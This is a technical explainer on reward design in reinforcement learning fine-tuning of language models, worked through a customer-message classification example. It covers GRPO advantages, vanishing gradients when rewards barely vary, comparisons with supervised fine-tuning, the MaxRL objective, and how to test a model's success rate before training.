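# Reward design and output-space restriction in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

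## How reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes how a language model behaves after its initial training. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful, improve mathematical reasoning and programming, and make models follow a required format.

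Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard order as pre-training on large collections of text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and then optimisation against a reward. In that last stage the model learns only from its own outputs, so if it almost never produces a good one, there is almost nothing for the reward to reinforce.

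### Tokens, probabilities and the policy

A language model handles text in units called tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. The vocabulary is large, about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

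$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The exponential keeps every probability above zero, though some may be tiny. The sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

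In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. Many implementations instead treat the whole output as a single action, which shortens the formulas. The output space is the set of tokens or complete answers, depending on how actions are defined, that the model can produce for a prompt.

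Suppose a company wants a model to file each customer message under one of four labels: Billing, Delivery, Returns or Account. Each label is a single token. The prompt contains a message ("I was charged twice in March") and an instruction to answer with the label alone, but the model begins "Sure, I can help with that". In this invented example, the four labels together have probability 0.0004 as the first token of the answer, and the correct one, Billing, has probability 0.0001. Assume the model stops after writing a label, and an output earns a reward of 1 if it is the correct label alone and 0 otherwise. The success probability $p$, the chance that one sampled output earns the full reward, is then 0.0001.

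If "Sure" has probability 0.6, it is 6,000 times as likely as "Billing". At temperature 1, the gap between their logits is then only 8.7, the natural logarithm of 6,000.

Real models often begin their responses with a chatty opening such as "Sure". In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with the answers the same models gave in full text. The two often disagreed, partly because models opened this way or refused to answer. The mismatch was especially common in models with heavy conversational or safety training.

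### Training on given answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from pairs of a prompt $x$ and a correct output $y$. It minimises the negative log-probability of the correct output, added up over its tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The correct output for the billing message is a single label (ignoring the end marker). The model gives that label a probability of 0.0001, so the loss is $-\ln 0.0001$, or about 9.2. If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, and uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.

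Training on correct outputs requires someone to supply them, and Liu and colleagues point out that good ones are expensive. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there may be no single correct answer, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each output the model produces.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

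*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning post-training as a loop. The training program draws a prompt, samples responses from the current model, assigns each a reward and adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. It then samples from the adjusted model, so the training data changes as the model does.

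The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It can also come from a checking program that applies a fixed rule, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one or running code against its tests. The customer-message task needs only a checking program.

In its simplest form, the policy gradient update for one sampled output is

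$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled output $y$ more likely. The number in front, the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, is the advantage. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a larger step when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

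The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(y)$, which training aims to maximise. The gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, this sum equals the average of $r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over outputs drawn from the policy, so it can be estimated by sampling outputs. The estimate doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a program that only returns pass or fail can supply it.

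Rewards from a handful of samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook with the same title as the survey) that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, so that most samples score 0 or 1. Subtracting the baseline $b$ leaves the expected update unchanged, provided $b$ does not depend on the output it is applied to. This is because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, and the baseline term therefore also averages to zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the expected reward for the prompt as the baseline to aim for, which gives an output credit for scoring above the model's average on that prompt.

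### Comparing outputs within a group

That average has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

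$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the customer-message model has already learned to answer in labels, and the training program samples eight outputs for one message. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one output were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and the others' would be −0.38, so a correct output is reinforced more strongly when correct outputs are rarer. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

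Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. This is harmless if the answer is a single label, but in a long solution it gives useful and useless steps the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. Larger groups give a steadier average and are more likely to contain both good and bad outputs, but they require more sampling.

The group mean in the formula includes the output's own reward, which breaks the independence condition on the baseline, but Lambert shows that leaving that reward out only multiplies the difference $r_i - \bar r$ by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. Some researchers drop this step because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. However, a prompt with one success among many failures may be especially worth learning from, and dropping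 the division removes its extra weight.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a term that lowers the objective as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. When $\beta = 0$, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, but many later projects that train reasoning with checking programs have omitted the penalty.

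### Four kinds of degenerate output

Researchers often use "degeneration" to mean repetitive text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, applies the term to repetitive or generic sequences and to high-probability loops that a model does not escape. For setting up a training run, a broader definition is more useful, in which a degenerate output is one that is useless for the task in a repeated way. These failures fall into four kinds that need different fixes.

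An output can be invalid because the model writes prose where the task needs a label. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on sorting security threats to 5G networks into six categories, with an instruction to list the categories and nothing else. Models frequently added explanations when the prompt lacked the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. The test had only six threats. Given no worked examples, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced no invalid outputs with the template and three (50%) without it.

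In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on a task much like the customer-message one. The models had to sort 200 news articles into four categories and reply with the category name only. Llama 3.1 8B had a macro-averaged F1 score, where 1 is perfect, of 0.53 with no example in the prompt and 0.86 with one. Unreadable answers count as errors, so a low score can mean that the model chose the wrong category or that it gave the right one in a form the checking program could not read. The parse rate, the share of outputs from which the program can extract an answer, helps to distinguish these causes. The parse rate also depends on the program, and Dwivedi and Soni had to correct their own parser after it badly understated the scores of a larger Llama model.

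The model can learn to give the same answer to every input, such as filing every message under Billing. If the four labels are equally common, it is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is the same as that of a model guessing at random. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Its experiments train a small network without correct labels, using the majority vote among the network's own answers as the target. Because all problems share the same parameters, an update made for one problem can shift the output on every other problem in the same direction, which pushes them all towards one answer. A version of the network built so that such shifts cancel out does not have this shared direction. Language models rewarded by a checking program differ greatly from this small network, which is rewarded for agreeing with itself, but they also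 share parameters across problems.

An output can parse correctly and still have useless content. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that models judging code comments sometimes returned valid but empty JSON (a standard format for structured data). This fault is harder to notice than prose in the wrong place because the output passes a parse check. In classification, the equivalent fault is consistently giving a message a valid but wrong label. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that all the outputs in a group often share one predicted label, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare.

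**Looping or runaway text.** *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes tight loops, in which a model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the length limit, and slower ones, in which it rephrases the same doubt for thousands of tokens. Looping became less common as instruction-tuning data improved and models grew, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and second thoughts, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't remove its cause. Penalising repeated tokens during sampling can backfire. In the one-neuron study, a strong penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at a single programming prompt run to the length limit with steadily worsening syntax.

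A response can fail to parse for several reasons, and the failure alone does not show which one applies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual inspection of responses that its parser could not read: 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly.

In the customer-message example, the visible fault is that the model answers in prose instead of with a label. Of 10,000 outputs sampled for the billing message, about 9,996 would be prose, three would be a wrong label and one would be the correct label, Billing. Billing has a probability of 0.0001 out of a total of 0.0004 for all four labels, so when the model does give a label, it is correct a quarter of the time, no better than random choice. If it answered only with labels, in the same proportions, it would still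 have to learn which label fits the message.

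## Why labelled examples fix outputs that rewards leave unchanged

Suppose the company trains the customer-message model on one labelled example, the message "I was charged twice in March" with the answer Billing. This immediately raises the probability of Billing, even though the model would almost never have written that answer itself. Reinforcement learning on the same message could run for a long time and leave the model still writing prose.

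Rewards can fail to change an output for two reasons. The model may never sample the correct label, in which case the reward has nothing to reinforce. The update would also be tiny even if the training program could calculate the effect of every possible output exactly instead of sampling. Drawing more samples makes a success easier to find, but it doesn't enlarge the update.

### Comparing the two gradients

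The simplest version of the problem has two outcomes: Billing, with probability $p$, and everything else. Let $z$ be the logit of Billing minus the logit of the alternative. The softmax function then gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $dp/dz = p(1-p)$.

With a reward of 1 for Billing and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is simply $p$. Supervised fine-tuning instead maximises $\log p$, the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Their gradients are

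$$\frac{d}{dz}\,p = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\log p = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p$$

At $p = 0.0001$, the reward gradient is 0.00009999 and the log-likelihood gradient is 0.9999, which is 10,000 times larger. Both gradients shrink towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, but only the reward gradient also shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0, where the model has the most to learn. The reward gradient is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25.

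The same relation holds for a full vocabulary, because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ for any parameters. If a prompt has only one correct output, the gradients from the labelled example and the reward point in the same direction and differ only in length. For the billing message, the labelled example raises the logit of "Billing" by 0.9999 and lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.6 (per unit of learning rate, treating the logits as the parameters). The exact reward gradient raises the first by only 0.0001 and lowers the second by only 0.00006.

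A higher learning rate could make up the difference if every prompt were equally hard and the gradients were exact, but real batches mix easy and hard prompts. Suppose the model already answers another message correctly half the time. That message's reward gradient is 0.25, about 2,500 times the billing message's, so it dominates any update they share. Under log-likelihood, its gradient is 0.5 and the billing message's is 0.9999, so the billing message has more influence on the update.

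The gap also adds up over training. For $p$ to rise from 0.0001 to 0.5, $z$ has to rise from −9.21 to 0. If training takes very small steps along the log-likelihood gradient, this requires 10.2 units of training time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If it follows the exact reward gradient instead, it requires about 10,017 units, nearly all of them while $p$ is still close to zero.

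### When every output in a group fails

Sampling makes the problem worse, because most groups of outputs for the billing message contain no success. A group of $G$ outputs contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, which is 0.08% for eight outputs, or about one group in 1,250, and 0.64% for 64.

In all the other groups every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group doesn't change the model unless the objective has another term, such as a KL penalty.

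When a success does turn up, the update is large, because GRPO gives a lone correct output in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65. Training on the billing message would therefore consist of long stretches with no signal and occasional large updates. Optimisers commonly keep a running average of past gradients, and this momentum can carry the noisy direction of one rare update through many later groups that have no signal of their own. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), which trains a code model to write and solve its own formal-verification problems, offers this as a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove that it does harm.

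The gradient stays small even with larger groups. Suppose the program samples 10,000 outputs for the billing message and one succeeds. The plain policy gradient averages over all 10,000, so that success moves the logit by roughly 1/10,000. This matches the exact gradient, so the extra samples only make the estimate more accurate.

### Penalising every failure

If every output in a group fails and the algorithm subtracts the group mean, scoring each failure −1 instead of 0 does not teach the model to avoid those outputs. Eight rewards of −1 have a mean of −1, so every advantage is still zero. The penalty only has an effect if the program does not subtract the mean for such groups.

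Without a baseline, a penalty's effect depends on which outputs receive it. If every output receives the same penalty, right or wrong, the penalty acts like a constant baseline and does not change the expected update. If only failures receive a penalty of 1, the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 for a success, which is the original reward minus 1. The expected gradient is then still the original $p(1-p)$, so the penalty adds noise but no information about the right answer.

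Suppose the model samples "Sure", which has probability 0.6, and the program assigns an advantage of −1. The logit of "Sure" falls by 0.4, and the logit of every other token rises by that token's current probability. Billing, with probability 0.0001, gains only 0.0001. If "Certainly" has probability 0.2, it gains 0.2, so the update mostly shifts probability from one chatty opening to another. When the model later samples "Certainly", the penalty lowers its logit and raises that of "Sure". Over many samples these changes cancel, except for a tiny net change in favour of Billing.

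Some algorithms apply the penalty only in groups where all $N$ outputs failed. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show that a penalty of 1, averaged over the group, then has an expected gradient of $(1-p)^{N-1}\nabla p$. For the billing message and a group of eight, $(1-p)^{N-1}$ is 0.9993, so the penalty nearly doubles the reward gradient, which remains tiny. Tajwar and Zeng's team drop these groups from training, which they found simpler and better in practice.

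A labelled example identifies the right output, while a failed sample rules out only one of a great many. Penalties are informative only when they differ between outputs, for instance when a wrong label receives a smaller penalty than a paragraph of prose.

### A bound based on reward standard deviation

The two-outcome calculation covers pass-or-fail rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which applies to any reward between −1 and 1 and to outputs of any length. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$,

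$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

The left side is the length of the expected gradient for that prompt. On the right, $L$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $\gamma$ is the most that the logits at any position in any output can change per unit of a small change in the parameters. The last factor contains $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward across the outputs the model gives to this prompt. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the expected gradient must be too.

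The odd exponent comes from the proof, which splits the outputs into those whose reward lies within a threshold $c$ of the average and those further away. Outputs near the average have almost the same reward, and a constant reward gives zero gradient, so together they contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Outputs far from the average can each contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\sigma^2/c^2$ and therefore their contribution to $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ makes both parts proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, and they add up to the bound.

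The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a prompt on which every output scores 0.5 has the same zero gradient as one on which every output scores 0. Earlier work had shown that gradients vanish when a softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, which language models seldom do. Gradients can also vanish when a model's outputs vary. The customer-message model could open its replies in a hundred different ways and still have a reward standard deviation near zero, because all hundred earn the same reward.

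For the billing message, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is about 0.01, and $\sigma^{2/3}$ is about 0.046. For a message with $p = 0.5$, $\sigma^{2/3}$ is about 0.63. The bound is about 14 times lower for the billing message, while the actual gradient in the two-outcome case is 2,500 times smaller. The theorem guarantees that the gradient vanishes as $\sigma$ does, but when pass-or-fail successes are rare, the gradient shrinks much faster than the bound. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a prompt with a large $\sigma$ may still have a small gradient.

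Razin and colleagues extend the result to PPO, whose objective adds a term for how far the policy has moved since the current round of updates began. That term is zero at the start of each round, so the same bound applies at that point. They also argue that Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt that contributes almost nothing before the rescaling still contributes almost nothing after it. Supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent limit, because its gradient need not vanish until the loss is close to its minimum.

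### Experiments with exact gradients

When reinforcement learning fails on a real language task, it is hard to tell whether the gradient was tiny or the samples were too few to estimate it. Razin and colleagues separated these two explanations by using classification problems with at most ten labels. With so few outputs, they could use the reward of every label to compute the expected gradient exactly, which eliminates sampling error.

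The experiments used three combinations of model and data: a small fully connected network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (small photographs), and BERT-mini on STS-B (pairs of sentences rated for similarity, with ratings rounded to six values). Each model first trained on several "correct" labels per example (five for images and three for sentence pairs), most of them chosen at random, and learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over them.

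During fine-tuning, each example then had a single correct label, with a reward of 1 for that label and −1 for any other. The model had already learned to give the new label for 90% of the examples. For the other 10% it had not, so almost all of its likely answers earned −1 and the reward standard deviation was small.

During 5,000 passes through the data, reinforcement learning easily reached a high reward on 90% of the examples but couldn't do so on the difficult 10% in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made reinforcement learning do even worse on the difficult examples, and changing the learning rate didn't noticeably help.

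In one variation, the researchers tested whether the low starting reward caused the stall by raising the reward for a wrong label on the difficult examples from −1 to 0.5, so that the model began with a fairly high average reward. Reinforcement learning stalled in the same way, as the theorem predicts, because the outputs still hardly differed in reward.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that a tiny gradient is an obstacle in its own right. They are artificial, because the researchers trained the models away from the right label before asking for it. However, this resembles the customer-message case, where conversational training has taught the model to answer in sentences.

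### Evidence from text generation

The same study looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO. For 5,000 training prompts in each dataset, they sampled ten outputs per prompt before and after fine-tuning to estimate the reward's mean and standard deviation.

Three datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence under set constraints). The researchers read the outputs and found that the starting model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. The rewards for these datasets already gave partial credit, because they measure overlap with a reference answer, but partial credit doesn't help if all the likely outputs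 earn about the same low reward.

If small reward variation holds reinforcement learning back, average reward should change more during training on prompts whose rewards vary more at the start. The table therefore gives the correlation between each prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in its average reward. The other columns give average rewards on the training prompts.

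| Dataset | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, SFT | Reward at start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
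| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning did not increase the reward, while supervised fine-tuning more than quadrupled it. The near-zero correlation for supervised fine-tuning (0.05) means that it improved rewards more or less regardless of how much they varied for each prompt at the start. On IMDB, both correlations are high because most prompts with little variation already had a high reward, so neither method could raise it much.

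Reinforcement learning did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the training prompts of IWSLT, DailyDialog and IMDB, so it isn't always the weaker method. It did worst, relative to supervised fine-tuning, on the datasets where low-variation prompts were most common. CommonGen fits this pattern less well because, although it is one of the three affected datasets, its correlation for reinforcement learning is the lowest of the seven.

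Correlations like these can't establish the cause, because sampling also rarely finds better outputs on prompts with little variation. The exact-gradient experiments do establish it, but on much simpler tasks.

### Training time in a simple model

Razin and colleagues also proved a gap in training time between the two methods for a linear classifier trained with an extremely small learning rate. The proof assumes that the inputs are orthonormal, so learning one example doesn't affect the others, and that the model starts with equal probability on all the wrong labels. The time needed to make the correct label the most likely one grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ with reinforcement learning, but no faster than $\log(1/\sigma)$ with supervised fine-tuning.

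Halving $\sigma$ therefore roughly quadruples the minimum time for reinforcement learning, but adds at most a fixed amount to the limit for supervised fine-tuning. The 10,017 and 10.2 units for the billing message fit this pattern. The assumptions don't hold for a language model, mainly because its prompts share parameters. Learning to answer easy messages with labels could raise the success probability on the billing message without any successes there.

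### How far the findings carry over

GPT-2 and T5-base date from 2019 and are far smaller and less capable than current models. Razin and colleagues note that they didn't test large models or rewards learned from human feedback. The theorem doesn't depend on a model's age or size, but modern models may start with almost no variation in reward less often, since instruction tuning makes them much more likely to attempt the task they are given.

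More recent experiments by Tajwar and colleagues support the main finding. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch on ImageNet, rewarding it for sampling the right class, which an untrained model does about 0.1% of the time. Plain reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of samples per image, while ordinary supervised training steadily improved the classifier.

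They caution that training from scratch may have contributed to the failure. Plain reinforcement learning did produce usable gradients on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model that already had some ability, but the gradients were still weak on problems the model rarely solved.

Razin and colleagues found that a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning largely removed the problem, but common adjustments such as a higher temperature did not. Tajwar and colleagues changed the objective instead.

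### Giving rare successes more weight

With pass-or-fail rewards, reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, while supervised learning maximises the average of $\log p$. Tajwar and colleagues designed MaxRL to approximate the supervised objective using only the ability to sample and check outputs.

Several training methods have an expected gradient of the form $w(p)\,\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of success on a prompt and $w(p)$ is the weight given to that prompt. The weight is always 1 in plain reinforcement learning. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about $1/\sqrt{p}$ when $p$ is small. In maximum likelihood the weight is $1/p$, which cancels the factor of $p$ that makes the reward gradient vanish.

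| Objective | Weight | At $p = 0.0001$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, exact mean and deviation | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, groups of eight | $(1-(1-p)^7)/p$ | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |

Only GRPO's weight rises again as $p$ approaches 1.

MaxRL rests on a series expansion of the logarithm:

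$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ sampled outputs all fail, so $1-(1-p)^k$ is pass@k, the probability that at least one is correct. Maximising $\log p$ therefore amounts to maximising a weighted mixture of pass@k for all $k \geq 1$. Plain reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms of the mixture, which gives a weight of $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$.

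The program doesn't have to calculate these terms one by one, because the gradient of $\log p$ equals the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over successful outputs. So the program samples $N$ outputs, sums $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the $K$ that succeeded and divides by $K$, whereas the plain policy gradient would divide by $N$. This resembles supervised fine-tuning with the model's own successes as the labelled examples.

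In practice the change takes one line of code. MaxRL divides each centred reward by the group's mean reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +7, and each failure gets −1. Because the method skips groups with no success, its expected gradient matches the series cut off at $T = N-1$.

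The cut-off sharply limits MaxRL's weight when successes are very rare. With groups of eight, the weight can't exceed 7, however small $p$ is. GRPO's weight of 100 in the table likewise assumes that the exact mean and standard deviation are known. With eight samples, its effective weight at very small $p$ is about 2.65, the advantage of a lone success. For the billing message, MaxRL would therefore learn less than three times as fast as GRPO on average, and far less than 10,000 times as fast as plain reinforcement learning. MaxRL needs thousands of samples per prompt to reach a weight in the thousands. With 10,000 samples, its weight would be about 6,300.

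### What MaxRL achieved

In the ImageNet experiment, with 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training, and GRPO improved but stayed behind. At a starting success rate of 0.1%, 1,024 samples contain about one success on average, so this is roughly the number needed to have a success to learn from.

The next test trained a small transformer of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. The researchers first gave the model a brief supervised phase so that it would sometimes succeed. MaxRL with four samples per maze then beat RLOO with 128, and it needed 16 to beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is a form of plain reinforcement learning whose baseline is the average reward of the other outputs in the group.

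On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear. With GRPO or RLOO, a model with 360 million parameters reached its peak accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving. The model's answers also stayed more varied with MaxRL, so extra attempts at a problem remained useful.

The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. When a perfect checker could pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the larger MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the GRPO model and the model before training each solved 23.

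The benefit may not appear in every setting. Yang used the same normalisation by the mean to train a 3-billion-parameter code model and, in early runs, saw no large or consistent difference in final performance compared with dividing by the standard deviation. Those runs weren't a controlled comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues.

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) questions whether maximum likelihood is the right target and defines a family of objectives with weight $p^{-\gamma}$. Here $\gamma$ is an adjustable exponent, not the sensitivity factor in the theorem. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain reinforcement learning, and $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood. Values above 1 emphasise rare successes more than maximum likelihood does.

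A higher exponent makes the update noisier. After sampling a group, the program averages the directions from the successful outputs and sets how far to move along that average. With one success in eight, plain reinforcement learning moves one eighth of the full distance, while the maximum-likelihood version moves the full distance however few successes there are. At $\gamma = 2$, the program would move 4.5 times the full distance based on a single output. Zheng shows that the variance of the update grows with the square of this multiple, and argues that the best exponent depends on the measure used to judge the model, how easily each prompt's success probability can change, and how much noise the run can tolerate. The argument is theoretical, with no training runs, so it doesn't supply a recommended value.

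Every method in this family multiplies a signal that requires at least one correct output. If none of the $N$ outputs is correct, MaxRL's update is zero, which Tajwar and colleagues list as a limitation. In the customer-message example, this happens in 1,249 of every 1,250 groups of eight outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on each message and its label avoids this problem because the training data contains the correct answer, even if the model would never have produced it.

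## Testing whether the starting model can learn from the reward

Sampling a few thousand outputs before training can show whether reinforcement learning has any successes to reinforce. If there are none, the same outputs help locate the fault, which may be in the model, the task, the sampling settings or the checking program. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, recommends running such a test first, because training can't help a model that always gets the minimum or maximum score.

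### Sampling and recording outputs

The test should use the same prompt template, temperature, length limit and checking program as the planned training run. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is a poor substitute. Aphale and Liu (2026) point out in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that a model with a good greedy score may still give nearly identical outputs at the training temperature.

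For the customer-message model, 200 messages spread over the four labels, with 32 outputs each, would be a reasonable start. Someone should read at least 50 outputs in full, including several that scored zero, before calculating anything. The next step is to record, for each prompt:

- the parse rate, and the share of outputs that hit the length limit
- the success rate among parsed outputs, which for four equally common labels should be compared with the 25% that guessing would achieve
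- pass@k, for k equal to the planned group size
- the reward standard deviation
- how often each final answer appears

The success probability $p$ is the parse rate times the success rate among parsed outputs. A low value of either can produce the same $p$, but the two problems need different remedies.

If $c$ of $n$ outputs are correct, the usual estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ outputs picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. With two correct outputs out of 32, pass@8 is about 44%. A high pass@k at a large $k$ shows that the model can solve a problem, but not that it does so often enough to learn quickly.

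For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group with $c$ successes is $\sqrt{c(G-c)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this number also sets the size of the GRPO update for that prompt. The update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient direction of the correct outputs and that of the wrong ones. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one and 0 for none. (The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the KL penalty.)

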